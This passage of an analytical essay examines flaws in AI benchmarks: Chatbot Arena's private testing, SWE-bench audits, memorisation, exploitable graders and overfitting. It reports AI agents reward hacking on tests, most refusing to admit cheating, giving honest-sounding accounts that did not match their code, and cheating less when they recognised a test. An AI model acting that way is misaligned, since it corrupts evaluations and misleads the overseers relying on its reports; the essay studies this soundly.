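A second pair was two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a 38-point gap, so voters probably did prefer one version. Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit of private testing.

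The two sides also disagree about who knew of the option. According to Arena, any provider could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear, which would have favoured the providers that knew they could.

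### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. At launch, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1,417 on Arena. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was a custom version optimised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for review, arranged to test the downloadable version, and said it would update its rules.

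Meta had disclosed the difference only through the word "experimental", which readers had to notice and understand. The case also weakens Arena's argument that fresh votes soon remove the effect of private testing. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they would not have corrected this score, because visitors may really have liked the experimental version as much as its rating implied. The rating was for a model that customers could not download.

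### Shares of the data and retired models

Developers whose models take part in battles receive prompts as well as votes. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models received 61.4%, open-weight models (which anyone can download) 29.7%, and models with fully open-source licences 8.9%.

Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's shares for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to count as open.

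Each developer's share of the prompts depends partly on how often Arena shows its models. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Unequal numbers of battles do not by themselves bias Bradley–Terry ratings, but they make some ratings less precise and give the leading developers more data to learn from. Private variants add to this advantage. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

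A developer's access to Chatbot Arena data also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

Arena had also stopped showing most of the older models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. The groups differ fairly little, and the incomplete list of retired models is the more serious finding.

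A retired model's old battles still affect the ratings of the models that remain. This becomes a problem when the prompts change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from that rise.

To see how this could affect a ranking, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Over 2,000 battles, the simulated visitors gradually moved from the first task to the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final order of the models. In another simulation, with seven models, four ended up in the wrong places because there were too few links between groups of models. The researchers chose the win rates and the gaps in the network themselves, so the simulations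 show that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the calculation reweights battles so that scores remain unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but not for one that no longer appears, because there are no recent battles to reweight.

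### Training on Arena's prompts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena often repeat prompts, which makes it easier to train for than a live test with entirely new questions each month. Among 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, removing each month's duplicates and near-duplicates cut that month's total by a fifth on average. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word.

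The researchers then tested how much training on such data could help a model. They trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for the same number of steps. Arena data made up none of the first copy's training mixture, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's own examples of instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

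They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's organisers had selected from visitors' questions. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better answer. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
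|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract. Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent the live leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many points the extra data would add to a live rating.

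The comparison does show that training on Arena data can make a model much better at answering new prompts of the kind Arena's visitors send, at least as scored by an automatic judge. The paper treats the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but they are weak evidence for that. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and a model could have become much better at ordinary conversation without scoring any higher on it. The result might also have been different if the first copy had trained on conversations from some other website.

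A better test would use open-ended prompts from people who don't visit Arena, such as a company's own customers. If the gain also appeared on those prompts, the data would have made the model more useful; otherwise, the model would have learned only what Arena's visitors ask and like.

The two groups probably differ somewhat, because Arena's visitors include many software developers and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A law firm that uses Arena to choose a model for summarising contracts is therefore relying on votes about rather different work.

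### Rigged votes

Voters can also cheat. An attacker has to work out which anonymous answer comes from the model they want to promote, then vote for it every time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not investigate this, but it cites several studies in which researchers found that attackers could easily identify models and raise their rankings with targeted votes. An attacker might be able to identify a model by asking who made it, which is how the paper identified private variants.

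An attacker needs relatively few votes to raise a model's score. A model with 3,000 votes and an even record against average opponents would need about 90 extra wins to gain 10 points. If it appeared in one battle in twenty, an attacker would have to open about 1,800 battles to find it 90 times. A program could do this easily if nobody stopped it, though it would be tedious for one person.

Arena tries to stop such programs with automated bot checks, limits on votes from one internet address, and software that looks for suspicious voting patterns. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data. The studies show that the leaderboard is vulnerable, but they don't show that anyone has changed its order.

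### Arena's rules at the end of 2026

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them, the public list of retired models. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the list dates from 15 June 2025.

| Recommendation | Current policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers receive the results of unreleased models privately and may withdraw those models | No |
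| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, within the limits of Arena's systems | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, price and performance, with no quotas | No |
| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments | Partly |
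| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The adjustments in the fourth row leave Arena considerable freedom. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits the example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

Other changes address parts of the problem. A provider whose model is listed early must now confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Under this rule, Meta could not have kept a customised Maverick on the leaderboard in place of the public one. Providers also cannot stop the testing of a model that is already public.

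If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the effect of luck in private testing, but they may not remove it. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes that overrate the model by 11 points with 2,000 fair new ones, the combined rating is still about 7 points too high. Counting only votes cast after release in the final score would remove this bias without requiring providers to reveal their unsuccessful variants.

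Arena has also started to show a rank spread beside each model's position, which gives the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. The spreads for the two identical Aya copies would have shown readers that their order was not meaningful.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). The Berkeley researchers Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang founded it with Ion Stoica, a professor who also co-founded Databricks. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

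The public leaderboard is free, and the company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports that the company's annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months of the launch of its business service.

Arena therefore earns money from the industry it ranks and has a commercial reason to keep large developers satisfied. None of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code, part of its data and a log of changes to its methods, which would make crude favouritism in the calculation risky. Outsiders are less able to check its decisions about which votes to discard, how often to show each model and how many private variants to accept. Most of the problems that *The Leaderboard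 Illusion* found were in such decisions.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which, according to its *Product Changelog*, rank models with automatic graders based on millions of visitors' past preferences. These graders can score a new model without collecting thousands of votes, but a developer could also optimise a model to exploit any flaw they have learned, such as a bias towards long answers.

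## Audits of fixed AI tests: SWE-bench and automated graders

SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, gives every model the same tasks and uses a program to mark the results. It is easier to audit than Chatbot Arena, which receives new prompts every day, because reviewers can check whether each task is marked correctly. Several groups did this in 2026 and found some faults that raise scores and others that lower them.

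### How a repaired bug becomes a test

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code and discussions are public on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a task works.

1. Someone reports a bug in one of the projects, and a contributor writes a repair. The repair arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it into the official code. It usually includes tests, which are short programs that check how the repaired code behaves.
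2. The model receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests.
3. The model changes the code.
4. The harness runs two sets of tests on the result. The first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so it should show whether the bug is gone. The second set passed both before and after, so it should show whether the model has broken anything else.
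5. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

This procedure turns years of ordinary maintenance into real tasks that a computer can grade. Its weakness is that the contributors wrote their tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

OpenAI noticed this early, and in 2024 it had software engineers examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task. It released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted the score in most major model announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

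### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and picked out 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task had not asked for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

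One of the overly strict tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of data a variable holds. Given the line

`def __init__(self, a: str = None):`

where `a: str` declares that `a` is text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The project's own repair did part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The bug report does not mention it.

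A model that names its function `read_type_hint` instead, or doesn't write a separate function, gets no credit even if its diagram shows exactly what the user asked for. The test file tries to import `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

The other common fault is testing for behavior that the task doesn't describe. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

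Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that were audited, 82 (59%) were faulty. That rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose those tasks after a strong model kept failing them. Overly strict tests make models fail, so the selection was bound to pick up such tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark because nobody audited the other 362.

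The selection also hid the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. Such tests pass incomplete repairs, so most tasks that have them would never have reached the reviewers.

### Fixes reproduced from memory

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. In June 2026, according to a table in the trade publication R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It therefore failed about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones.

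OpenAI's reviewers described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a better model might pass some of them legitimately by guessing an unstated name from the conventions of the surrounding code. But a model can also pass because it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

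OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised answers. It gave another model, GPT-5, the reference solution to each task and up to 15 turns to elicit the answer from the model being tested. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the tested model produced, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

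This is good evidence of contamination in all three models, but it does not show how much contamination raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish a count of the memorised tasks, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted might have solved the task without having memorised it. OpenAI's figures therefore do not establish its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training.

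It is more convincing on how the two faults, overly strict tests and contamination, interact. When a test requires the name `get_annotation` but the task doesn't mention it, a model benefits greatly from having seen the original repair. An overly strict test is therefore partly a test of memory, and the models that gain most from contamination may do so on the tasks that are unfair to other models.

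### SWE-Bench Pro and the second retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew this advice less than five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

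This time an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, some prompts left out requirements or misled the model, and some tests were weak enough to pass incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

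Because the filter covered every public task, the 30% describes the whole set, unlike the earlier 59.4%. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, which is only a minimum, so the replacement was not obviously sounder than the test it replaced. The 30% could be too low, because neither group of reviewers looked at the 445 unflagged tasks, or too high, because both groups worked on tasks already under suspicion and may have been readier to find faults.

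The 57-point rise amounts to about 417 more tasks solved. Broken tasks cannot explain all of it. Even if the leading model had gone from failing to passing on all 249 broken tasks, another 168 gains, or 23 points, would have come from tasks that no reviewer faulted. Faulty tests also could not have raised the score by themselves, because the same tests were there when the best score was 23.3%. The models had become better either at programming or at getting the answers in other ways.

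The Decoder reports that in mid-June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index after finding that some models had copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the 57 points came from copying, from memory and from skill.

### OpenAI's interest in the choice of test

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, and a vendor can gain by choosing the test, as Oracle did when it built a contest around Query 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, R&D World's June 2026 table listed Anthropic's two leading models at 80.3% and 80.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test on 8 July, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

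When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73, and one point behind Anthropic's newer Fable 5.

There are also reasons to take the audits seriously. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test weeks before OpenAI's retraction. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and had told the industry to adopt SWE-Bench Pro, so both retractions required it to admit a mistake. Anyone can look up the pyreverse task and see the import error.

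The more serious objection is that OpenAI published its findings without the label for each task, as Jatin Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. With the labels, Anthropic or anyone else could remove the broken tasks, recalculate the scores, and check whether the 20-point lead remained. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes such results. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorisation to their own SWE-Bench Pro scores and continue to publish the scores.

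### Three faults, and which of them are Goodhart's law

Contamination and weak tests inflate scores, overly strict tests lower them, and a published score shows only the net result. Suppose a model can properly repair 70 bugs out of 100. Strict tests reject 12 of these repairs, weak tests accept 5 incomplete ones, and the model passes 7 more tasks by remembering the answer. Its score of 70 matches its ability, although the benchmark has misjudged 24 tasks. A second model with the same ability but no memory of the answers scores 63. If the organisers then correct only the strict tests, the scores become 82 and 75. Both are now too high, and contamination still gives the first model a 7-point lead.

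The overly strict tests in SWE-bench are unrelated to Goodhart's law. They were there from the start, and they would make models' scores inaccurate even if nobody cared about the scores.

Contamination is harder to classify. SWE-bench draws on 12 popular public code projects, which AI developers would probably collect for training even if no benchmark used them. Contamination from such routine collection is accidental, but Goodhart's law applies if a developer trains on the tasks to raise the score, or leaves them in the training data because removing them would lower it. A memorised fix looks the same in each case, so OpenAI's audit cannot show which happened.

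Weak tests are also present from the start, but they do limited harm while a model's patches are real attempts to repair the bug. Developers now train models partly by rewarding measurable results, such as passing a set of tests. A model trained this way may learn to pass tests by any method that works, even one that leaves the bug in place, which is Goodhart's law in a fairly strict sense.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

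Maintainers may reject a repair that passes every test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the tasks. The code came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each pull request.

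The reviewers also assessed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

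METR's margin of error of about 5 points does not include the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline is based on only 47 repairs, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. There is little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is less certain than the 5-point margin implies.

Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or did not properly fix the bug. The serious rejections show that some tests in SWE-bench Verified are weak, a problem that OpenAI's February audit was poorly suited to find.

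METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and then revises. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints.

METR and OpenAI got very different results, but they were asking different questions. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, and found faults in 59.4% of its 138 tasks. METR asked whether a test had actually rejected an acceptable one. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected valid repair in only one task. Chance alone does not explain the difference, since one in 27 is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 19%. However, a model can fail an unfair test with code that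 was wrong anyway. OpenAI's tasks were also ones that a strong model had failed repeatedly, while METR's failures included ordinary mistakes by weaker models. METR's figure is probably the better guide to how often strict tests deny these models a point, and OpenAI's to why the last few tasks were so hard to pass.

If developers' efforts to raise the automated score were making it a worse measure of quality, the gap between that score and maintainers' judgments should widen with each generation of models. METR found that the automated score rose faster, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore shows a gap between the automated score and the quality it is meant to measure, but leaves open whether Goodhart's law has widened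 it.

More recent models also differ in how much of their passing code meets a higher standard. Senior SWE-Bench, a test from the data company Snorkel, publishes one score for whether the code works and a second, "tasteful" score that also counts its design and quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports these results.

| Model | Code works | Code works and is well made |
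|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 comes first on one measure and last on the other. METR had also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. The second column is also a proxy, because it depends on one company's idea of good code. But a buyer who must maintain the code for years would want to see both columns.

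### Graders that can be fooled

Many newer tests are for agents, models that carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Their graders have to check more than a single answer, so more can go wrong. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on the benchmark TAU-bench.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, systematically searched for such weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes their program, which audits a benchmark by looking for ways to score well without doing the work. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing and desktop computer use. It found 219 separate flaws and reached near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

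The audit shows how high a score an agent could get by cheating, but not that any published score was obtained that way. The researchers also used the same program to alternately find and fix weaknesses in four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, which cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

OpenAI's February audit reported tests that rejected correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues cite it as having found tests that incorrect solutions could pass. The mistake matters because rejecting correct solutions makes a score too low, while accepting incorrect ones makes it too high.

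### How often agents cheat

Agents exploit such weaknesses without anyone telling them to. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking makes comparisons between models inaccurate. It also makes them unfair because, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out, it penalises models that keep to the intent of their instructions.

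Estimates of how common cheating is depend heavily on how closely someone looks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes starting with o3's suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks. METR then read every run in the affected groups and found many more attempts, since people who check only high scores would usually miss the attempts that failed. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, an earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of its records. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode reports a far higher rate, although he counted only successful attempts and tested different models.

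Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and reviewed each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and cheating multiplied some models' scores by as much as five. This is the clearest measurement of how much cheating affects a score, though it applies to one kind of task. Explicit warnings that cheating would mean failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced cheated passes, and four cheated more often when told not to.

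Other tests that summer had similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found so much cheating that it could not score the model, according to R&D World.

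By December the newest models were doing much better. On 1 December the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
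|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table mostly compares developers, and only a few pairs of models show change over time. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison is less direct because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line. The margins of error are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

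These rates cannot be used to correct a score on SWE-bench or Cybench, because they come from different tasks. The same models had quite different rates on another benchmark, still in development, where a researcher writing as peralice found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 (peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). At first peralice thought the runs flagged by the grader were false alarms, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but on closer inspection the descriptions did not match the code.

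Peralice also took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a model may behave better when it recognises a test of cheating than it does in real work, and the low rates in December would partly reflect how recognisable the tests were.

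## Experiments with fresh questions: how much of a score is overfitting

OpenAI found that models had memorised some SWE-bench answers, but could not tell how many points this added to their scores. Researchers can estimate such effects by creating a new test in the same way as the old one and running the same models on both. If a score depended on the specific questions in the old test, it should be lower on the new one.

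### What a fall in scores can mean

Suppose four models take an old test and then a new one. The table gives two ways the new test might turn out.

| Model | Old test | New test, if its questions are harder | New test, if model A was overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| B | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| C | 81% | 71% | 77% |
| D | 74% | 63% | 70% |

If the new questions are harder, every model loses between 8 and 11 points and the order stays the same, so a buyer who chose A because of its old score still chose the best model. If A was overfitted, the average fall is smaller (about 7 points instead of 9.5), but A loses 16 points and drops to third, so the buyer chose the third-best model.

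The size of the average fall is therefore a poor measure of overfitting, and the change in ranking is a better one. Even an unchanged ranking does not rule out overfitting, because if all four developers had overfitted to the same degree, the scores would look much the same as if the new questions were harder.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers competed to build programs that could name what was in them. They tuned their programs on the same test images year after year. Statisticians would expect this to cause overfitting. To find out whether it had, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, hired online workers to check them under the original instructions, and ended up with 10,000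 new images. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories of tiny pictures.

Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The top model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third, though its score matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

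The latest models lost slightly fewer points than the early ones, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores. On CIFAR-10 this is partly because a model that scores 98% makes so few errors that even a large proportional increase lowers its score by only a few points. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the weakest model in the paper's summary table less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The results show no sign that overfitting grew over the decade, but I would not conclude from them that later models were more robust.

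Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder, and they showed how easily this can happen. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how many of the workers had agreed that a photograph belonged in its category. Models scored 2 points higher than on the old test when agreement was highest, but 12 points lower on the version meant to match the old test.

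This doesn't fully explain the fall, since workers agreed about as often on the matched version as on the old images. Recht and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out overfitting that affected every model by the same amount.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of matching difficulty by randomly dividing each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their score on the public part after each submission, but their score on the private part only when the competition ends. Because the division is random, the two parts should be equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably been overfitted to it.

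Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, one of which received 35,247 submissions. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by the share of correct answers. In most of these the two scores nearly matched, and even among the top tenth of submissions the gap was typically under one point. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the test data had not been split in a properly random way, and the other four had very little independent test data.

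Scores held up across random splits of a test but fell when people rebuilt the test by hand, which suggests that most of the drop on ImageNet came from differences in the new images rather than from overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. The figure comes from classification contests, so it may not apply directly to programming, but SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro each have fewer than a thousand public tasks. The researchers also did not analyze rankings, because closely matched competitors swap places by chance even without overfitting.

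### How a leaderboard gives away its answers

The Kaggle result is surprising because a competitor can deliberately overfit without knowing anything about the subject. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret.

1. The competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and notes the score of each.
2. About half score above 50%, by luck. The competitor keeps those and discards the rest.
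3. For each question, the competitor takes the majority answer among the sets that are left, and submits that.

Each set that survives is right only about 0.6 percentage points more often than chance, but a majority vote over 500 of them adds up these small advantages. The final submission would score about 61% on the leaderboard, because every score the organiser returned contained a little information about the hidden answers. It would still score 50% on any new questions.

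With Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard shows a competitor a new score only if it beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 71%, a submission that scores 71.6% and one that scores 40% both get "71%". The Ladder also rounds scores, so a submission that scores 72.4% gets "72%". Random guesses rarely clear the margin, so the competitor learns almost nothing from them.

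Under an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, the proven limit on the error depends on the logarithm of that number, and the same increase raises it by only about a quarter. The Ladder also does little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore the 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, a few places in the top ten changed, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

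However, the guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A company that tests many private variants of a model has an advantage similar to that of a competitor with many accounts.

Blum and Hardt also suggest why ordinary contests show so little overfitting. A researcher who ignores small gains and builds only on versions that clearly beat the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. But neither the rule nor the habit helps when the answers are public, as they are for many tests of language models.

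### GSM1k

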